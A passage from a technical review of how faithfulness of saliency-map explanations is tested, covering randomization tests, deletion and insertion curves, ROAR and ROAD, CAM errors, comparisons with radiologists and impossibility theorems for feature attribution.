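This argument is weaker at the end of the test, when every layer is random and no learned features remain. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed even then. But random filters also respond to edges, as the one-filter network shows, and nobody has established how different a faithful map of a fully random network should look. Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations, but they would use the test only to check whether randomization changes a method's maps at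 all, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Revised tests

Hedström and others proposed two repairs in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), and described them in more detail in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024). One of them, Smooth MPRT ("model parameter randomisation test"), averages the maps of about 50 noisy copies of an image before comparing them, so that a method gains less from being noisy. It also starts randomizing from the bottom of the network. Gradient methods did worse under this version, while Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

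Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of maps altogether. It measures how disordered a map's values are by their entropy, $\xi$, and calculates the relative rise after randomizing the whole network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where *e* is the original map and $\hat{e}$ the map of the random network. If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5. The idea is that a faithful map should carry less information once the network knows nothing. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranks above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the order that Adebayo and colleagues reported.

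Neither ranking is very reliable. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly below purely random attributions under the new score. Hedström and colleagues tested how consistently each version of the test behaves under small and large disturbances, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Efficient MPRT scored between 0.55 and 0.74, and the original between 0.52 and 0.69.

Every method tested produced heatmaps that changed to some degree when the network was randomized, so every method passes if any change counts. This includes Guided Backpropagation, which failed in 2018 because its maps changed too little. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large a change should be required to pass, and there is no theory for setting that threshold.

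### How researchers use the test in 2026

The test is still common, but recent authors use it more cautiously. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends it as one of several steps for validating Grad-CAM, along with altering the highlighted regions and comparing the maps with expert annotations. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticisms. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather-forecasting network, adds a useful control by comparing each map with the input, which can reveal a method that merely copies it.

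Whether a method passes a randomization test can still depend on how the maps are compared. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that one method's maps before and after full randomization had a negative rank correlation, and that the most important tenth of the image patches overlapped about as much as chance would produce. Yet the maps' cosine similarity was 0.963, which by itself would suggest that the method clearly failed. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and roughly equal. For example, the maps (5, 4) and (4, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though they rank their two pixels in opposite orders.

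*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) compared several relatives of Grad-CAM on 60 brain scans. The table gives the absolute rank correlation between the original map and the map produced after randomizing the network from the top down to the named stage.

| Method | Classifier only | Down to a middle block | Down to a shallow block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
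| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues conclude that the LayerCAM and Eigen-CAM maps depend more on image structure than on anything the model learned. The first column doesn't quite show that. Eigen-CAM extracts the main pattern in the feature maps and doesn't use the classifier, so randomizing the classifier can't affect it. Its correlation drops when the feature layers are randomized too, so it does depend on learned features, but it can't show why the network chose one class over another. That matters for the tumour scans, where LayerCAM's brightest point fell inside the tumour more often than that of any other existing method in the comparison, even though its map barely depended on the layer that makes the diagnosis.

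*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a similar result. Randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16 left the maps of a method called SplitLRP with a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps, compared with 0.42 for the plain gradient. The paper cites the randomization test's known shortcomings and treats it as a complementary diagnostic.

*FedXCrop* (2026) tested heatmaps from a crop disease classifier by randomizing its layers. With the classifier layer and the last feature block randomized, SmoothGrad maps still had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. The paper calls this a partial failure and cautions readers to consider it when interpreting SmoothGrad's good localization scores. But SmoothGrad's correlation fell to about 0.3 or less when earlier layers were also randomized. Unchanged lower layers and noise averaging might explain much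 of the early stability, so the result is weaker evidence against SmoothGrad than it seems.

Some authors read too much into a passed randomization test. *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM maps of diseased leaves became nearly uniform when the weights were randomized, and concludes that the learned weights produce the localization. That is a fair inference about where the pattern came from, but a network that had learned to recognise diseases by the soil or the lighting would also have passed.

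### Identical outputs and different maps

As shown above, a heatmap sometimes stays the same when the network changes. It can also differ between networks that give the same answers for the same pictures. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built pairs of such networks and found that some methods produce different maps for them.

The two networks differ only in how they encode a picture. If the second network receives every input with a constant vector *m* added, changing the bias of each first-layer neuron from *b* to $b - w^{\top} m$ cancels the shift:

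$$w^{\top}(x + m) + b - w^{\top} m = w^{\top} x + b$$

Everything after the first layer is then identical, including the gradients. In the experiment, the first network's input digits had black encoded as 0 and white as 1, while the second's had black as −1 and white as 0. Both networks classified 98.3% of digits correctly.

A picture with one white pixel and one black pixel shows how gradient times input can change with the encoding even when the output does not. The picture is (1, 0) in the first encoding, and the second encoding subtracts 1 from each pixel, giving (0, −1). The first network computes $x_1 + x_2$ on the first encoding, the second computes $x_1 + x_2 + 2$ on the second, and both output 1. Gradient times input gives (1, 0) for the first network and (0, −1) for the second, so in the second heatmap the white pixel gets no credit and the black pixel counts as evidence against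 the class.

Integrated Gradients makes the same switch if its baseline is zero in both encodings, because zero means black in one and white in the other. If the baseline is a black picture in both encodings, it gives (1, 0) for both networks. In the experiments, the shift affected LRP but not the plain gradient or Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation therefore passes this test but fails the 2018 one, which is a good reason not to treat any single check as a measure of overall quality.

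An analyst who knows about the shift can correct for it by adding *m* to the baseline as well. This leaves the difference between input and baseline unchanged, so Integrated Gradients gives the same map again. If the analyst doesn't know about the shift, a standard choice of baseline may not help. When Kindermans and colleagues used a checkerboard as the constant vector, it appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps for every baseline they tried, even though it had no influence on the predictions. Preparing images routinely involves shifts, so two hospitals that prepared the same X-rays differently could get different heatmaps from equivalent classifiers. Sarpong and Commey note that people can also manipulate heatmaps on purpose while barely changing the predictions.

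### What a pass or a failure justifies

Suppose a Guided Backpropagation map of a chest X-ray outlines the lungs, and the map looks the same after someone randomizes the whole network. The outline is then no reason to think that the trained network used the lungs, even for that one patient. Failing this test can therefore remove a map's support for the weakest of the three claims, that a region mattered to one prediction, and so for the two stronger claims as well. The network may still have used the lungs. The same method may also be informative on another task, so a developer should run the test on the model and images in question instead of relying on a published list of good and bad methods.

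Passing the randomization test shows only that the weights affect the map. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass, since changing the weights would produce completely different noise. Even when a map is faithful, passing doesn't show whether the network is sound. The heatmap for the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag would stop highlighting the tag's corner after randomization, just as a sound classifier's heatmap would stop highlighting the horse.

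The dispute about rankings is over whether a method's score on the randomization test predicts how faithful its maps are. Researchers could settle it with pairs of trained networks that are equally accurate on ordinary images but rely on different features, such as the horse in one and the tag in the other. They would create this difference through training, confirm it by editing images, and measure how often each method's maps show which network relies on which feature. If the methods that change most under randomization also did best here, on many tasks, it would be reasonable to rank methods by the test. If Guided Backpropagation did as well as the gradient, as it did in the few examples from Yona and Greenfeld, there would be no reason to trust the ranking. This comparison doesn't require knowing what a faithful map of a random network should look like. It is also closer to the choice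 a hospital faces, because any faulty classifier it might buy will have been trained too.

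## Whether the highlighted regions drive the prediction

A heatmap that changes with the network's weights may still highlight regions that don't drive the prediction. The direct way to check is to remove the highlighted pixels and measure how much the network's score changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this by hand when they cut the copyright tag out of a horse photograph. Automated versions repeat the test on thousands of images, and their results are commonly used as evidence in papers that call a heatmap method faithful.

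### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the class score after each step. If the highest-ranked pixels drive the prediction, the score drops early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order. With a good map, the score rises early and the area is large.

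Suppose a picture has four patches and the network's score is $0.6x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3$, where $x_i$ is 1 if patch *i* is visible and 0 if it has been removed. The fourth patch has no effect. The table compares a map that ranks the patches correctly with one that ranks them backwards.

| Test and order | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, 1-2-3-4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
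| Deletion, 4-3-2-1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Insertion, 1-2-3-4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Insertion, 4-3-2-1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 |

Both tests rank the correct map higher here because each patch contributes separately, which is rarely true of a deep network. If either of two patches is enough for the full score, removing just one changes nothing, but restoring just one brings back the full score. Deletion measures whether a region is necessary given the rest of the picture, and insertion measures whether it is sufficient without the rest.

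Both tests also use only the pixels' rank order. Maps with the values (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) and (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) therefore get identical results, although the second map assigns the useless fourth patch almost as much importance as the first patch.

Deletion and insertion are still standard tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method to do well on them, so the method's scores are no longer independent evidence that its maps are faithful.

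### Unfamiliar pictures

As with the grey square over the wheelhouse, the score may fall only because the altered picture is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it in that form. A steep deletion curve may therefore depend little on which pixels were removed first.

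The result also depends on what replaces the pixels. Take the model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 5), where the score is 8. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score by 3 and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 5, so the best map ranks $x_2$ first, as gradient times input does. If removing a feature instead means reducing its value by 1, the drops for the same model and input are 3 and 1, and the best map ranks $x_1$ first, as the plain gradient does.

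*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar reversal for linear models. When zeros replace the features, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE (which covers the image with many random masks) get the best deletion scores. When random noise is added to the features instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad score best. The paper also ranks more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion ranking varied widely with the replacement, so a researcher could choose a replacement that favours a particular method.

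Insertion rankings were much more stable, but this is not necessarily an advantage. Picard and colleagues measured how familiar each picture was to the network by the distance between the network's internal response to it and the nearest response to an ordinary picture. About 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the pictures were still very unfamiliar, whereas about 80% of the deletion score accumulated while they were still fairly familiar. Insertion therefore favours maps that quickly make a blank picture look normal again, whichever replacement is used.

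A good replacement for a removed region would take away information without making the picture strange. None of the usual replacements did both, and neither did filling the gaps with a generative model. For most of them, the network confidently labelled a picture filled entirely with the replacement. Picard and colleagues propose generating a replacement image for each network that leaves the features just before its output inactive. This improved the trade-off between the two goals but did not remove it.

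### Removal with retraining

Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar kinds of images by retraining. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the pixels it ranks as most important with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. Any loss of accuracy should then come from lost information, because the new network was trained on images altered in the same way.

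The first test of the idea used artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. Without retraining, even the worst possible ranking, which ranked the informative features last, looked good because accuracy fell quickly as features were removed. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left.

They then applied ROAR to ImageNet and to collections of bird and food photographs, training five networks for each condition. Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation maps did worse than randomly chosen pixels and no better than an edge detector. Averaging noisy maps with SmoothGrad didn't help. But two related methods did far better than random. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, measures how much they vary.

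This result was influential, but the retrained network is not the network that the map was supposed to explain, so ROAR can give low scores to the maps that would be most useful for validation. Suppose that every horse photograph had a copyright tag and a classifier relied only on the tag. A faithful map would mark the tag. If the tags were removed, a new network would learn to recognise the horses, accuracy would hardly drop, and the map would score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone, and they recommend removing pixels in several stages to catch this. But a faithful map of the tag classifier need not mark the horse at any stage.

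Two later papers found further problems. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. For example, a network may have to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and removing it leaves a grey hole on the same side. The retrained network can use the hole's position to answer, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network that received only the shapes of the removed areas reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that received the full photographs.

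Rong and colleagues hide the holes by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves for all of them together. They ranked eight explanation methods twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when a fixed grey value replaced the removed pixels, and 0.61 with the new filling. Retraining also became nearly unnecessary, since the rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first. The resulting test, ROAD (remove and debias), takes about 1% of the time of the test with retraining.

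More consistent rankings can still share a bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred heatmaps before running the tests. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the network, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD.

The likely reason is that removing a solid block destroys more of a picture than removing the same number of scattered pixels, whose values can be guessed from those around them. Song and colleagues demonstrated this on bird photographs by removing pixels at random, without using the network to choose them. When they removed half of the pixels at scattered positions, retrained networks were right 71% of the time, compared with 28% when they removed one random rectangle of the same area. The same effect may also partly explain why VarGrad and the squared maps did well in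 the original study, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two appeared to remove whole objects.

Song and colleagues also give a counterexample with two pixels, where the label always equals the first pixel and the second is irrelevant. A map that shows which pixel a model relies on will sometimes mark the second one. ROAR then removes that pixel, and the retrained network can still predict the label from the first. A map that always marks the first pixel contains no information about any model, but it gets a perfect ROAR score.

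### Seven methods on breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much such choices matter when classifying breast MRI scans. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. Their classifier was a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and uses attention layers to pass information between them. It processed each scan as a series of slices.

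The team compared seven heatmap methods. Two use only the attention weights. The other five also use the gradient of a class score. These include Grad-CAM, a variant called HiResCAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers with gradients. The team removed patches in steps of 5% and recorded the network's confidence.

They removed patches in four ways. The first three replaced them with extreme black, extreme white or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the image unchanged but stopped the network from using the patch. Masking is possible because a transformer handles patches as separate items. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for some of the methods, where lower is better.

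| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored close to random removal, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse than it. The black value was far outside the range of intensities in the test scans, so a few black patches probably disrupted the network wherever they were. With attention masking, all four methods clearly beat random removal.

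In Poolpol and colleagues' results, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the first two places in every column, and their confidence intervals overlapped. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. The replacement mainly determined whether the test could detect any difference, so a developer who had used only black patches might have concluded that heatmaps of this network were worthless.

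The second problem they describe is unfair comparison. Attention maps are the same for every diagnosis, while Grad-CAM produces a different map for each. Deletion tracks the confidence in one diagnosis, so it favours methods that produce a map specific to that diagnosis. For a fairer comparison, the researchers averaged the gradient-based maps over all three diagnoses, ignoring the signs of the gradients. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 of the simplest attention map. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from using class information. Poolpol and colleagues acknowledge that the averaging is crude, and other ways of removing the class information might worsen Grad-CAM's result less.

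The maps' appearance was a poor guide to their scores. In the paper's malignant example, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, though their average deletion areas differed considerably. For scans without a lesion, the two best methods had similar scores but visibly different maps.

The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, although it separated malignant cases from the rest fairly well, with an AUC of 0.81. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a map should be faithful to a weak network too. They are right, but the methods could still rank differently on a stronger network.

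### A map of pixels the network cannot use

Removal tests are indirect because nobody knows in advance which regions drive the prediction. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network for which part of this is certain.

They started from VGG-16, whose convolutional layers produce a stack of feature maps that fully connected layers then turn into class scores. They removed the last step that shrinks the feature maps, which left grids of 14 by 14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they kept every weight attached to the bottom nine rows at zero throughout training, so only the top five rows could affect the class scores.

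Each cell in those five rows responds to a large area of the photograph, including pixels below the cell's own position. The team traced the connections back to the input and found that the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the picture, couldn't influence the output. The network still classified images reasonably well, with the correct label among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the block.

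The researchers then made two sets of 100 pictures, one by splicing photographs together and the other with an image generator. Each picture showed two animals of the same kind, one above the other, with the lower one mostly or entirely in the blocked area. To measure how much of a heatmap fell in the blocked area, they divided its magnitude there (the square root of the sum of squared values) by its magnitude over the whole picture, a ratio that should be zero.

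Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on the spliced pictures and 21.6% on the generated ones. Five related methods scored between about 19% and 33%, and Eigen-CAM, which doesn't use the class score, scored above 50%. A uniform map would score about 49%. Grad-CAM therefore marked the blocked area less than the rest, but a viewer could still see the lower animal highlighted and conclude that it had contributed to the prediction.

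The error arises because Grad-CAM multiplies a whole feature map by one number, the average gradient. Suppose a feature map has two cells, with an activation of 1 at the top and 3 at the bottom, and the network's score is twice the top activation. The gradients are 2 and 0, which average 1. Multiplying both activations by 1 gives the map (1, 3), which is brighter at the bottom even though that cell has no effect on the score.

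HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives (2, 0) in this example, and it scored zero in the experiment. But it made the opposite mistake of leaving out pixels that could influence the answer. Its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, though only 24% was blocked. This happened because the software stretches the grid over the picture as if each cell responded only to the pixels directly beneath it, when cells higher up could also respond to pixels in the middle.

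Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the problem arises before training. In a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM is positive on average wherever the blocked half of the picture contains anything but black. They point out that Grad-CAM passes the randomization tests, so passing them doesn't rule out this problem.

The mistake of replacing the gradient with its average matters in networks whose later layers treat positions differently, such as VGG-16. Many modern classifiers, including ResNet, average each feature map before computing the class scores. The gradient is then the same at every position in the last feature maps, so averaging it doesn't change the heatmap.

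### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists

In many medical studies, researchers skip removal tests and check whether the heatmap highlights the diseased area. In the benchmark that Harvard Catalyst reported on, heatmaps were worse than radiologists at locating abnormalities in chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. Two radiologists provided the reference by outlining ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. Three others outlined the same findings independently, which showed how closely experts agree. The researchers tested seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion, and combined 30 networks for each classifier.

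One measure was overlap, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. The other was the hit rate in the pointing game. Grad-CAM with a network called DenseNet121 generally did best, but its overlap was on average 24.0% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower.

Results for individual findings differed widely from the average. For lung lesions, which are often small, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists'. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was more than twice theirs. Maps were worse for small findings and for those with long or irregular shapes, as one would expect when a coarse grid is stretched over the image. Maps could also be poor when classification was accurate. The networks recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an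 AUC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point lay on the device in only 35.5% of cases.

This is good evidence against using the maps to show a doctor where the disease is, but much weaker evidence about the networks because, as the researchers acknowledge, their comparison can't show whether the map or the network caused a miss.

### Training that moves the heatmap onto the tumour

If poor localization is the problem, a developer might train the network until its maps look better. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested what this achieves. They trained two versions of a ResNet-50 using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with one of three types of brain tumour. The first had ordinary training. The second also had a penalty whenever the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped slice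 differed from the original slice's map flipped or cropped the same way. This second version never received the tumour outlines.

The researchers measured localization in two ways and faithfulness in three: deletion, insertion and IROF. IROF divides the picture into regions, removes them in order of average attribution and gives a higher score when the model's confidence falls faster.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training | Better if |
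|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | higher |
| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% | higher |
| Share of total attribution inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% | higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| IROF | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

Both localization measures improved for all three tumour types. Of the three faithfulness measures, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Reporting only hits and insertion could have made the new maps look better in every way.

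The disagreement doesn't prove that faithfulness stayed the same. The insertion and deletion scores varied by 0.06 or 0.07 between the five splits of the patients, more than the differences in the table, and the team used only one random seed. The extra training also changed the network as well as its maps, and a network less affected by blanked pixels would get a worse deletion score even if its map were equally faithful. The results still support the title's claim, since they don't show that moving the map onto the tumour made it more faithful.

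This is especially important for this data set because radiologists chose which slices of the three-dimensional scans to include. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* shows that this choice reveals the diagnosis, because a classifier can achieve high accuracy without any information about the tumour itself. Pituitary tumours, for example, grow at the base of the brain, so a slice chosen to show one also shows the anatomy around it. A network could therefore learn to recognise the level of the slice rather than the tumour.

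Akter and colleagues' results for pituitary tumours are what we would expect from such a network. Both versions of the network correctly classified over 94% of these tumours, but the map's brightest point fell inside the tumour in only 7% of cases with ordinary training and 13% with consistency training. The maps mostly failed to locate the tumours, but if the networks did recognise the slice, the maps were faithful and were a reason to investigate. Akter and colleagues rightly say that their experiment can't establish which explanation is correct. Covering the tumour with realistic healthy tissue and checking whether the diagnosis changed would be more informative than measuring overlap again.

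Approving a medical classifier because its heatmaps fall on the right organ is therefore a mistake, and so is rejecting a heatmap method because its maps fall elsewhere. A map can fall on the right organ and still mark an artefact, such as the sharp brain edge that skull removal created in the Alzheimer's study. Tinauer and colleagues compare skull removal to the questioner whose unintended cues guided the horse Clever Hans. Choosing heatmap methods because their maps fall on the right organ, or training networks to produce such maps, could hide evidence that a classifier uses a shortcut and make it look more trustworthy.

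### Tests on vision-language models

*Saliency-R1* (2026) applies deletion and insertion to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures in words. The test measures the probability the model assigns to its original answer after 5%, 15% or 30% of the pixels have changed. The paper's maps did at least as well as those of six other methods, but deletion and insertion have the same weaknesses here as for classifiers.

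*AnswerMap* (2026) uses a test with better controls. It makes its maps by cutting the picture into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands and asking the model about each band separately, for example whether it contains the object in question. Each cell's value is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. This takes 16 further queries and no access to the model's internals.

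To test a map, the researchers greyed out the eight cells of the picture with the highest values on the map, an eighth of the picture, and repeated the original question. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, for questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) and about everyday scenes (GQA).

| Removed region | TextVQA | GQA |
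|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-based relevance | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random region | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The random regions show that a grey area alone seldom changes the answer. Blurring the cells instead of greying them gave almost the same results on TextVQA, so the choice of replacement probably didn't produce the ranking. On GQA, removing the cells with the most attention changed fewer answers than removing random ones. This model's attention maps are therefore poor evidence of which parts of the image an answer depended on. This matters because attention maps are easy to display and seem to show which parts of the image the model used.

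The result supports the claim that the marked region often mattered to individual answers, but it doesn't show how the model used the region. When a question asks what a sign says, almost any model would fail if the sign were hidden, however it works internally. Nearly half of the correct TextVQA answers also stayed correct after the marked region was removed. In those cases the map may have missed the relevant area, the picture may have contained the information twice, or the model may have guessed from the wording of the question. The random regions had the same number of cells as the marked ones, but Song and colleagues' results suggest that the cells should also have been arranged in the same way, since removing solid blocks does more damage.

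### Networks whose true reliance is known

All these tests would be easier to interpret if researchers knew what the network relied on. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network is built to ignore certain pixels, so a heatmap that highlights those pixels marks too much. However, the design doesn't establish which of the remaining pixels matter.

Researchers can design artificial images so that they know which feature a network must use to classify them. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, generated images of simple cells in ten classes. Each image comes with a reference map that marks the whole cell and, separately, the feature that distinguishes its class. Three of the classes are rectangular cells that differ only in the main colour of their borders. A network that reliably tells them apart has to use the border, so a map that marks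 only the inside of the cell is wrong even though it lies on the right object. Tjoa and Guan also object that the pointing game counts a hit based on a single pixel, and they score every pixel of the map instead.

Even here, we know only roughly which part of the image the network uses. Any stretch of the border shows its colour, so a network might use a single corner or the whole outline. If it uses only a corner, a faithful heatmap would score badly against a reference map that marks the entire border. Blocking part of the image, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did, would narrow the possibilities, because a network with access to only one corner of the border has to use that corner.

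Researchers could also check the removal tests with pairs of networks like those proposed for judging the randomization test, where one network relies on the object and the other on the background. They would score many heatmaps of both networks against the region each network is known to use, then calculate deletion, insertion and ROAD scores for the same maps. If a test ranked the maps correctly for both networks, it would be worth using on ordinary networks, where that region is unknown. Consistent rankings would not be enough, because a test could consistently give better scores to a neat outline of the object even when the network was using the background. The comparison would be most convincing with real scans into which researchers had planted the feature that determines the label, since artificial cells are much simpler than chest X-rays.

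## Whether an attribution predicts how the output changes with the input

A removal test shows at best that a region, as it stood, mattered to the output. People often also want to know which way the output would move if the region changed. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a radiologist might ask whether a denser shadow would raise the estimated probability of disease. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for a family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, reading a positive attribution as a yes to such questions can be no better than guessing.

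### The task and the theorem

The task is to determine, using only the attribution, which of two ways the model behaves near one input. In algorithmic recourse, which means advising people how to change an unwelcome decision, the question might be whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. In a search for spurious features, it might be whether the output responds to the feature.

Take rising and falling as the two behaviours. A test is any rule that turns an attribution $\phi$ into one of these two answers, possibly with some randomness. If $h(\phi)$ is the probability that it answers "rising", then

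$$\text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \text{ rising}} h(\phi(f)), \qquad \text{specificity} = \inf_{f \text{ falling}} \big[ 1 - h(\phi(f)) \big]$$

Sensitivity is thus the chance of a right answer for the least favourable rising model, and specificity is the same for the least favourable falling model. Someone who ignores the attribution and says "rising" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem is that every test satisfies

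$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

so none has a better guarantee than a biased coin.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Here, a method is complete if its attributions sum to $f(x) - E[f(X)]$, the model's output minus its average output over a distribution of baseline inputs. A method is linear if the attributions for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of each model's attributions, $\phi(af + bg) = a\,\phi(f) + b\,\phi(g)$.

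There are two further assumptions. The first is that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this. The second is that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the question is about. If the baseline is a black picture, this holds for any pixel clearly brighter than black, unless the question covers changes all the way down to black.

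### Opposite models with the same attribution

When a model has a single feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal $f(x)$ minus the average of *f* over the baseline. This difference does not give the slope of *f* at $x$.

Suppose the input is *x* = 0.1 and the baseline is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Near the input, one model equals *x* and another equals −*x*, so the first model's output rises with *x* and the second's falls. Their outputs at the input are 0.1 and −0.1. If these are also their average outputs over the baseline, both models get an attribution of zero.

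Such averages are easy to arrange with one ReLU that stays off until *x* passes 0.5:

$$f(x) = x + c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad g(x) = -x + c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

The added term is zero near 0.1 but adds *c*/16 to the average. The attributions are therefore 0.1 − *c*/16 for the rising model and −0.1 − *c*/16 for the falling one, so the right choice of *c* can give either model any attribution.

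| Attribution wanted at x = 0.1 | c for the model that rises there | c for the model that falls there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14.4 | −17.6 |
| 0 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| −1 | 17.6 | 14.4 |

In the middle row, the two models have equal attributions, although the first rises over the whole range and the second falls. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that limiting how steep a model may be doesn't help either. A model that equals *x* above about −0.55, but whose output rises as *x* decreases below that point, also gets an attribution of zero, and its slope stays between −1 and 1.

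The general proof works the same way. To any model, we can add a function of each feature alone that is zero throughout the neighbourhood, which leaves the model's behaviour near the input unchanged. By linearity, and assuming that an added function contributes nothing to the attributions of features it ignores, each feature's attribution shifts by the attribution of its added function. That shift is the function's value at the input, which is zero, minus its average over the baseline. These averages can take any value, so the attributions can too. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same attribution. The test must treat them alike, so if it returns "rising" with probability *p*, its sensitivity is at most *p* and its specificity at most 1 − *p*.

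In the earlier example, the attribution (½, ½) was consistent with "and", "or" and an average. The theorem extends this ambiguity to every attribution.

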